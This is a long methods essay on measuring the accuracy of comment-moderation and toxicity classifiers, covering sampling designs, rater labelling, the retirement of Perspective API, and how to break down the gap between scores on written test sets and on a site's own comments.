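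In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that strata based on a trained classifier greatly reduce the labelling needed to estimate recall. If the classifier's scores are worthless, the strata all contain the same share of violations and stratifying saves no labelling, but the weights still make the estimate right on average.

### Letting classifiers choose the comments

More elaborate designs give every comment its own chance of selection, π, and weight its label by 1/π. This works only if the tester knows π for each labelled comment and π is above zero for every comment in the population.

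Pooling does not meet that second condition. Information retrieval researchers use it to test search engines. They combine the top results from many engines and have people judge only those. Rahman and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech. They collected a large random sample of tweets, trained five kinds of model on each of five older datasets, and kept every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold. Raters then labelled a random selection of the kept tweets. The researchers had first tried labelling only the top-scoring tweets, but found less varied hate that way.

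About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful, so finding them took far fewer labels than it would have in a random sample. The selection also included hateful tweets that a keyword search would miss. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a list of hate terms, about 15 contained none. A BERT classifier trained on part of this data caught 55% of the hateful test tweets with a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 hateful test tweets without one. Fifteen tweets are too few for a firm estimate, though the lower detection rate fits the earlier results on word lists.

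The pool excluded any hateful tweet that none of the models recognised, and weighting cannot correct for comments that had no chance of selection. The models were also trained on older datasets, most of them built by keyword search. A tester can correct for the missing comments by treating the pool as one stratum and everything outside it as another, and labelling a random sample of the second.

Rahman and colleagues also tried active learning, in which a model picks a tweet to label, learns from the label and picks the next. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels, though it could choose only among tweets already in the pool. Active learning is useful for collecting training data, but in a test set its results can't be weighted by selection probability, because the model always takes its top choice.

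*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) uses random sampling to estimate the F1 of image classifiers for very rare categories. The method alternates between two steps. It uses the labels so far to estimate how likely an image with a given score is to be a positive, then draws the next batch with probabilities based on that estimate. With as few as 100 labels, the F1 estimates had a variance of 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07. Sets chosen for one classifier also worked well for testing others, which would let a site reuse its labels. To save labels, however, the method draws only from the highest-scoring images and accepts a small bias from leaving out positives with lower scores. That would be risky for comments, because implicit abuse often gets low scores.

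In their study of "you", Yue and Vance propose a sampling design called Threadsafe to measure how toxicity, as people would label it, changes with a comment's place in a conversation. A tenth of the labelling budget goes on a pilot sample spread over different classifier scores and reply depths. A simple model then learns to predict the human label from the classifiers' scores and the comment's position. The remaining labels are collected in four waves, and the model is updated after each one. Comments are more likely to be selected if the model is unsure about them or if they have a large effect on the result. At least a tenth of each wave is drawn uniformly at random, so every comment can be selected, even if the model is wrongly confident about it.

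The estimate combines the model's predictions, p, with the human labels, y. For the later waves, the number of violations is:

estimated violations = the sum of p over all comments + the sum of (y − p) / π over the labelled ones

A bad model widens the confidence interval, but it doesn't bias the estimated number of violations. If the model gives each of 1,000 comments a 2% chance of being a violation, it predicts 20 violations in total. Raters label 100 of the comments, each selected with probability 0.1, and find 4 violations where the model predicted 2. The correction is (4 − 2) / 0.1 = 20, so the estimate is 20 + 20 = 40. If the model had predicted 10% for every comment, the estimate would still be 100 + (4 − 10) / 0.1 = 40.

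Yue and Vance simulated audits on data that people had already labelled in full. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time. Coverage was about as good with labellers built to mislead the audit, including one whose scores were correct at the top of a thread and reversed further down. With 250 labels, using one wave instead of four made the intervals 30% wider. A thousand human labels were enough to reject the false rise in toxicity in Claude Haiku's results.

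They didn't test the design on balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, which are both ratios of such totals, so the same formula can estimate each part. These ratio estimates have a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. A site without a statistician would probably do better with three or four strata, which provide much of the benefit.

### Which harmless comments to include

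Some test sets take their positives from comments that moderators removed and their negatives from everything still online. Samory had logs from 49 Reddit communities that also recorded which comments moderators had reviewed and approved. Approved comments were much closer to removed comments than to unreviewed ones in toxicity, swearing and anger.

Samory trained simple word-based classifiers to tell removed comments from one of the other two kinds, then tested them on telling removed comments from each kind. Each set contained equal numbers of the two classes, so these median accuracies are also balanced accuracies.

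| Negatives in training | Tested on removed and never-reviewed comments | Tested on removed and approved comments |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | 74% | 58% |
| Approved | 60% | 66% |

The classifiers trained on never-reviewed comments recognised only 46% of approved comments as acceptable. Samory concludes that such systems would remove over half of what moderators approve, and that testing on approved comments is harder but more realistic. I agree for a tool that sorts a review queue. A filter that runs on every comment mostly processes comments that nobody would ever review, so testing it only on approved ones would make it look much worse than it is. For such a filter, the negatives should be a random sample of all harmless comments, with a separate true negative rate for the approved ones.

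Few outsiders can see which comments moderators approved. Samory tried several substitutes for approved comments as training negatives. The best were unreviewed comments with the lowest user ratings and unreviewed comments most similar to removed ones, which raised the share of approved comments that the classifier recognised to 54% and 53% respectively. Near-misses like these are also useful in a test set, as long as they form a separate stratum and are weighted to match how rare they are.

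Unreviewed comments also need labels. If 6.25% of them are violations, as Park and colleagues estimate for 2016, then assuming that they are all harmless would lower the measured TNR of a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 from 0.95 to 0.90, because violations it correctly flagged would be counted as false positives.

### Labelling the sample

Raters should apply the site's own rules and see what its moderators see, including the parent comment when they label a reply. Raters who saw the parent comment labelled far fewer replies in news comments as toxic than raters who did not, so leaving it out can change most of the toxic labels.

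A pilot round is worth running before the main labelling. Rahman and colleagues labelled 4,668 tweets in trials before the 4,999 in their main set, and found that many raters were marking pornography as hateful, so they rewrote the instructions. Park and colleagues had each rater practise on 30 comments with known answers and admitted only those who did well on the last ten. They did not tell raters that an algorithm had flagged the comments, since raters might have deferred to it. However, these raters judged the flagged comments while the first author judged the unflagged sample, so part of the difference between the two samples could come from who judged them. It is safer to mix comments from all strata and give them to the same raters.

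Extra raters help most on comments that someone has marked as violations, because when violations are rare, wrongly marking 1% of harmless comments is enough to halve the measured TPR. To reduce the reading, one person can read everything and two more can read only what the first one marked. In a set of 20,000 comments with 200 violations, a first rater with that 1% error rate wrongly marks about 200 harmless comments. The other two read these along with the real violations, which makes about 20,800 readings in all, compared with 60,000 if all three read everything. If the raters err independently, a majority vote leaves about 4 of the 200 wrong marks. In practice more would remain, because raters share some misconceptions. The plan also can't recover violations that the first rater missed, so the extra raters should read a random selection of unmarked comments too.

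Yue and Vance simulated another plan, in which three raters label each comment and two more label it if the first three disagree. This took 3.6 raters per comment on average, and the intervals were 7% wider than with fixed labels. With one rater per comment, the intervals were 53% wider than with fixed labels.

Comments that raters disagree on should stay in the set. Rahman and colleagues discarded 274 tweets because a rater's final verdict contradicted the same rater's earlier answers. Many of these were probably borderline, and leaving out borderline comments makes any classifier look better.

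The tester must remove comments that also appear in the classifier's training data, since the classifier may have memorised them. Other duplicates should stay in the sample, because if a spammer posted the same insult 300 times, the site has to moderate all 300 comments. Raters can label the text once, and the tester can count it as often as it appears in the sample. The copies are still only one piece of evidence about the classifier, so the bootstrap should resample whole groups of identical comments.

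The same goes for comments by one author or from one thread. In a well-known set of hateful tweets that Rahman and colleagues describe, one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets. A classifier's TPR for racism on that set mostly measures how well it recognises that user's style.

Sampling designs that find more violations also expose raters to more of them. In the example with 1,000 labels, raters would read 105 violations with the even split and about 20 with a random sample. Park and colleagues warned their raters about the content, let them stop at any time, and paid them after every 30 comments so that nobody had to keep going to get paid.

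### Keeping classifiers out of the reference labels

A classifier can help choose which comments people label, but it should not supply the labels. Suppose the flags from the classifier in the stratified example, which flagged 5,000 of 100,000 comments, were used as the labels. Its balanced accuracy would be 1.00 instead of 0.74. A perfect classifier would flag the 1,950 real violations, but only 1,000 of them are among the 5,000 flagged comments, so its TPR would be 0.20, its TNR 0.99 and its balanced accuracy 0.60.

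For years, researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes this loop in its review of 241 papers that used or studied the service. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes, such as flagging harmless tweets in African-American English, was marked correct when it repeated them.

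The labels also changed without notice, because Jigsaw retrained the model and published no version numbers. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking. Human labels can be wrong too, but they don't change, and a tester can publish the instructions and votes behind them.

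Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering users no direct help with moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to check or extend results that depend on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that older work still has a fixed reference for comparison. For new tests, they recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated classifiers whose weights anyone can download. They also recommend that any measuring tool be independent of the systems it evaluates. A language model used in place of Perspective isn't independent if the classifier under test is the same model or was trained on its output.

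Their archive contains record identifiers and scores, but not the texts. Samory also released only identifiers, so that when users delete a comment from Reddit, it also disappears from the dataset. This protects people who regret what they posted, which matters more when a test set also stores parent comments and the names of those involved. But the set also shrinks over time, and probably not at random, since users and moderators are more likely to delete violations than harmless comments.

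## Comparing written and web test sets to find the cause of a gap

A good sample of web comments can show that a classifier's balanced accuracy falls from 0.91 on written items to 0.74 on a site's own comments, but it can't show why. The web comments may be harder for any classifier, this classifier may have learned cues that only written items contain, or the two test sets may follow different rules. These causes need different remedies, and a tester can separate them, at least roughly, by changing one thing at a time.

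### Two training sets and two test sets

A developer can train one copy of a model on written items and another on web comments, then test both copies on both kinds of text. Everything else has to match, including the base model, the number of training examples, the share of violations, the raters and the moderation rule. The rule matters most because the same text can need opposite labels on different sites, as Dong and colleagues showed. Test items shouldn't share a template or an author with the training data.

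In each hypothetical outcome below, the score of the classifier trained on written items falls from 0.91 to 0.74. The other classifier's scores show how to interpret this drop.

| Likely explanation | Trained on written items: written test, web test | Trained on web comments: written test, web test |
|---|---|---|
| The web set is harder | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.73 |
| The written training data is at fault | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.88 |
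| The two datasets have little in common | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.90 |

If the classifier trained on written items and the one trained on web comments both score lower on the web test set by a similar amount, the web comments are probably harder, and new training data may not help much. If the web-trained classifier does well on both sets, the model can handle web comments and the written training data is the likely problem. If each classifier does well only on its own kind of text, either both learned cues specific to their training data or the labels in the two datasets are based on different definitions of a violation.

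Real results will often fall between these. Suppose the web-trained classifier scores 0.85 on written items and 0.82 on web comments, a drop of 0.03, while the classifier trained on written items drops by 0.17. If each classifier gains equally from being tested on its own kind of text, the web set's extra difficulty is the average of the two drops, 0.10, and the gain is half the difference between them, 0.07. A classifier trained on neither dataset gives a rough check, since its score should drop by about 0.10. The comparison of *PersonaHate* with Detoxify-BERT included such classifiers, but its test sets followed different labelling schemes.

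*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested many image classifiers on new photographs collected to match ImageNet, a standard test set. Accuracy fell for every classifier, by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking stayed almost the same, and the paper concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Comparing classifiers that all learned from the same collection can't rule out a fault in that collection, so the comparison here also needs the web-trained classifier.

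Written text can also be harder to classify than web text. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Meta's LlamaGuard-1 was right on only 21% of a set of generated comments, compared with 50% to 98% on six existing datasets. People had little trouble with the generated comments, and the majority of annotators was right on 96% of a sample of 100.

In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the two-by-two test in Portuguese. They trained one version of a base model on ToxSyn, which GPT-4o Mini generated, and another on ToLD-BR, a set of tweets. The table gives the share of toxic items each version caught.

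| Training data | Tested on ToxSyn | Tested on ToLD-BR |
|---|---|---|
| ToxSyn (generated) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| ToLD-BR (tweets) | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Models trained on either dataset failed badly on the other, but the datasets differ in more than who wrote the text. Every toxic item in ToxSyn attacks a minority group, while only 124 tweets in ToLD-BR are labelled as such an attack. The model trained on tweets was therefore trained on few examples of the kind of abuse in ToxSyn, and the model trained on ToxSyn had not learned to flag ordinary insults. Brito and colleagues conclude that the two datasets represent distinct tasks.

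Another of their results supports that reading. They trained a separate ToxSyn classifier for each group and tested it on social-media posts that attacked the same group. Average recall was 0.64, not far below the 0.70 on ToxiGen, a generated dataset that they translated into Portuguese. Performance therefore seems to have dropped much less on social media when the targets matched. However, recall doesn't measure how many harmless posts these classifiers would flag.

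### Checking one cause at a time

The two-by-two test shows whether the training or the test set is the more likely problem. Further checks can divide the gap into smaller parts. Take the classifier for the rule against attacking left-handed people, trained on written items. On the written test set, it has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.92. The web set has 200 violations and 2,000 harmless comments according to the site's moderators. The classifier catches 100 of the violations and wrongly flags 40 harmless comments, for a TPR of 0.50, a TNR of 0.98 and a balanced accuracy of 0.74. (With a stratified sample, each count here would be a weighted total.)

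Checking the labels first makes sense because every later calculation uses them. The tester shuffles the two sets together, hides the source and the old labels, and has the same raters label every item by the written set's rule. Suppose they leave the written labels unchanged but reject 40 of the web violations, mostly insults unrelated to handedness. The classifier had flagged seven of those 40. Under the new labels, it catches 93 of 160 web violations and wrongly flags 47 of 2,040 harmless comments, so balanced accuracy is 0.78. The difference in labels, a concept shift, accounts for 0.04 of the fall.

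The site still has to deal with those 40 insults if its own rule bans them. Hiding the source from raters may not fully work either, since they can often recognise a templated sentence.

Next, the tester sorts the violations into explicit and implicit ones. Of the 160 violations in the web set, 64 (40%) are explicit and 96 are implicit. In the written set, 80% are explicit. The classifier catches 51 of the explicit web violations (0.80) and 42 of the implicit ones (0.44). If the web set had the written set's mix of violations, the TPR would be 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.73 instead of 0.58. Balanced accuracy would then rise to 0.85, provided the mix of harmless comments is the same in both sets, so the subpopulation shift accounts for 0.07 of the gap.

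A tester can also match the two sets on difficulty instead of kind. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) did this for the two ImageNet test sets, measuring difficulty by how often people agreed that a photograph fitted its label. After it corrected for errors in that measure, the fall in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6. For comments, a tester could use the share of raters who agree on a label, but with only three or five raters, all of them will agree on some borderline comments by chance.

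*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method that can match the two datasets if nobody has sorted the comments. The method trains a second classifier to tell the datasets apart. When the datasets are the same size, it weights each item by the estimated chance that the item came from the other dataset, so text that could plausibly belong to either counts most. A moderation classifier produces the same output for identical text, so if the weighted texts match, any remaining difference in error rate must come from the labels.

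Cai and colleagues suggest different remedies for different parts of a drop in performance. If the relationship between text and labels has changed, the classifier may need new labels or more information, which for comments could mean the parent comment. Where the classifier does poorly on text that was rare in training, it needs more examples of that text. Their method requires some overlap between the datasets. If the second classifier can identify almost every item's source, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and it is more practical to compare the datasets within a few broad kinds of comment, such as explicit and implicit abuse.

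To check for a score shift, the tester chooses a new threshold on a separate sample of web comments. Suppose the site accepts a lower threshold that wrongly flags about 6% of harmless comments. On the original web set, the classifier then catches 56 explicit and 60 implicit violations and wrongly flags 122 harmless comments. With explicit and implicit violations weighted as in the written set, balanced accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.88, so the old threshold accounts for 0.03 of the gap.

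The separate sample should come from the same site. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) found that a YouTube comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to count as toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. How researchers collected the sample matters too. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) chose its Perspective threshold on 16,000 labelled Reddit comments, aiming for a precision of 0.75. That collection deliberately under-represented non-toxic comments, as the paper acknowledges, so precision on a random sample of Reddit comments would probably be lower.

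The last check is for cues the classifier may rely on, such as the phrase "left-handed people", which the written items use constantly, while the site's users write "lefties". The tester replaces "lefties" with "left-handed people" in every web comment and changes nothing else, much as Yue and Vance replaced "you". At the new threshold, the classifier now catches 59 explicit and 64 implicit violations and wrongly flags 143 harmless comments. Balanced accuracy with the written set's mix is 0.90, so the phrase accounts for 0.02 of the gap. Making the reverse change in the written items should lower the classifier's score on them. If it doesn't, the phrase is probably not the reason.

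### Why the order of the checks matters

These checks account for all but 0.01 of the fall, but two of the parts would have been different if the tester had changed the threshold before adjusting the mix.

| Change | Part of the fall, mix adjusted first | Part of the fall, threshold changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Same raters and rule | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Same mix of violations | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| New threshold | 0.03 | 0.05 |
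| Same phrase | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unexplained | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The new threshold catches 18 more of the 96 implicit violations but only five more of the 64 explicit ones, so it helps more when implicit abuse is common, as it is on the site. It also brings the two detection rates closer together, so the mix of implicit and explicit violations matters less. The effects of the phrase and the threshold also overlap, because a missing cue lowers scores and a lower threshold can partly make up for that.

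Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) deal with this in *Why did the Model Fail?* by averaging each change's part of the gap over every possible order of the changes. This average is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Averaging just the two orders in the table gives 0.06 for the mix and 0.04 for the threshold. Four changes can come in 24 orders, and the full calculation needs a score for each of the 16 combinations of changes.

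However, averaging does not determine which shifts the tester should consider. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same loss could come from a change in the labels or a change in the inputs, depending on how the data arose. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* reports a similar problem in estimating toxicity from Perspective scores. Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit in late 2022 if each class kept its usual spread of scores, but more toxic if each score kept its usual meaning.

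The smaller parts are also uncertain. The 0.02 for the phrase comes mostly from catching seven more violations, and its 95% interval is about ±0.02 even though the comments are otherwise the same. I would change the threshold first, since that takes no work and raises balanced accuracy from 0.78 to 0.83 with the site's own mix. The developer should then add implicit abuse to the training data. The evidence about the phrase is too weak to justify much work on it without a larger sample.

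### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer who has several labelled datasets but no comments from the site can use leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one and tests it on the one left out. This gives a more realistic estimate of performance on the site than ordinary cross-validation, which usually mixes all the data, splits it into parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the others, so that every dataset appears in both training and testing.

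*When Benchmarks Lie* compared cross-validation with testing on a dataset left out of training, using 105,000 chatbot prompts from 18 datasets. Its classifiers were linear probes, simple models that take a language model's internal activations as input, trained to recognise malicious prompts. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out. Across four language models, cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. The datasets' official test splits didn't reveal this gap because they came from the same sources as the training data.

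A similar probe correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often gave away the answer. This isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 12.5 points higher in cross-validation on five datasets with a more even mix of both classes. AUC also hardly changed when the researchers removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, so they don't claim that these features caused the gap.

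The same method works for comments, but the gap may differ in size. The prompt datasets included emails, tool calls and attempts to extract passwords, which are easy to tell apart by format alone. Most comment datasets look more alike and contain both violations and harmless comments, so recognising the source should help a classifier less.

Still, the drop can be large for comments too. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reports that some older models lost about 30 points of macro-F1 or more on a new dataset. Part of the loss was due to original scores that were too high. One model had extracted features from the training and test data together, and another study had duplicated examples before splitting the data. Training on many datasets, as leave-one-dataset-out testing does, might reduce the drop.

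Comment datasets differ in what they count as a violation. If one dataset counts any insult and the others count only attacks on protected groups, any classifier trained only on the others will score lower on that dataset. Relabelling a sample from each dataset under one rule would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

The datasets that remain in training also matter. For example, a developer who leaves out HateCheck but keeps DynaHate still trains on similar text. To study the gap between written and web text, a developer should leave out all the written datasets together, and then all the web datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that accuracy on two datasets of harmful requests was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were.

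Even a small drop on the dataset left out doesn't guarantee good results on a particular site. If researchers found all the web comments by searching for slurs, that dataset will have the same bias as the rest. The method is useful for comparing ways of training a classifier, but the final test should still use the site's own comments.

### What written items are good for

Written items are useful for testing whether a classifier can handle a specific case. A site may get only one or two credible threats a year, so even a large random sample of its comments will probably contain none. A tester can write 50 threats instead. If the classifier catches them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 6%, but only for threats like those 50.

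Minimal pairs, which change one detail of a sentence, can isolate a weakness that would be hard to see in web comments. On HateCheck's templates, a BERT model that Röttger and colleagues trained on the Davidson tweets was right on 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of the sentences about each of the other groups. The sentences differed only in the group they named, so a difference in topic or tone can't explain the lower score for women. In the same tests, Perspective was right on only 4% of sentences such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die".

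A failure of this kind proves that the classifier has a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters on a site. A pass proves even less. Röttger and colleagues warn that good performance on a HateCheck test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using the tests alongside real-world hate speech.

Written items can also test whether a classifier follows the definition behind its training data. *DefVerify* (2024) extended HateCheck to check models trained on six hate-speech datasets against the definitions behind those datasets. For most of the datasets, the models failed to recognise some kinds of hate that the definition explicitly mentioned. A random sample might have contained too few examples of those kinds to reveal the failures.

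Another good use is regression testing, or rerunning the same items whenever the classifier changes. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* reports that Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. A site that scored a few hundred fixed items every week could have caught the change quickly and adjusted its threshold. Written items suit this purpose because they contain no users' personal data and nobody will delete them, but developers should keep them out of the training data.

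### What to report

A test report should give TPR, TNR and AUC, with confidence intervals, separately for written items and web comments. Under the site's own labels, the invented classifier would have a TPR of 0.50 ± 0.07 and a TNR of 0.98 ± 0.01 on web comments, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 on written items. The lower TPR and higher TNR suggest that scores are lower on the web and that a new threshold might help. Balanced accuracy alone, at 0.74, would not show that the two rates had moved in opposite directions.

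A macro-F1 score can look merely poor even when a model misses almost every toxic item. Brito and colleagues' tweet-trained model had a macro-F1 of 0.35 on ToxSyn but caught only 10 of 2,472 toxic items.

Combining the sources into one AUC is risky, because a classifier may score well by recognising the source. Reporting a separate AUC for each source avoids this, as long as each source contains both classes. The report should also state how many violations the web results are based on.

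The tester should fix the threshold before looking at the test results and report what data it was set on. A threshold set on curated text may perform very differently in use. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), one detector of malicious chatbot prompts flagged about 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users at thresholds meant to flag 5%. If the tester also tries a new threshold, they should test it on comments that were not used to choose it and report the results next to the original ones.

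Readers also need the rule, the instructions to raters, the dates of the comments and the exact version of the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who used Perspective often chose a threshold separately for each study without documenting the decision. If two such studies report different toxicity rates for the same comments, a reader can't tell whether the threshold or one of Jigsaw's unannounced updates caused the difference.
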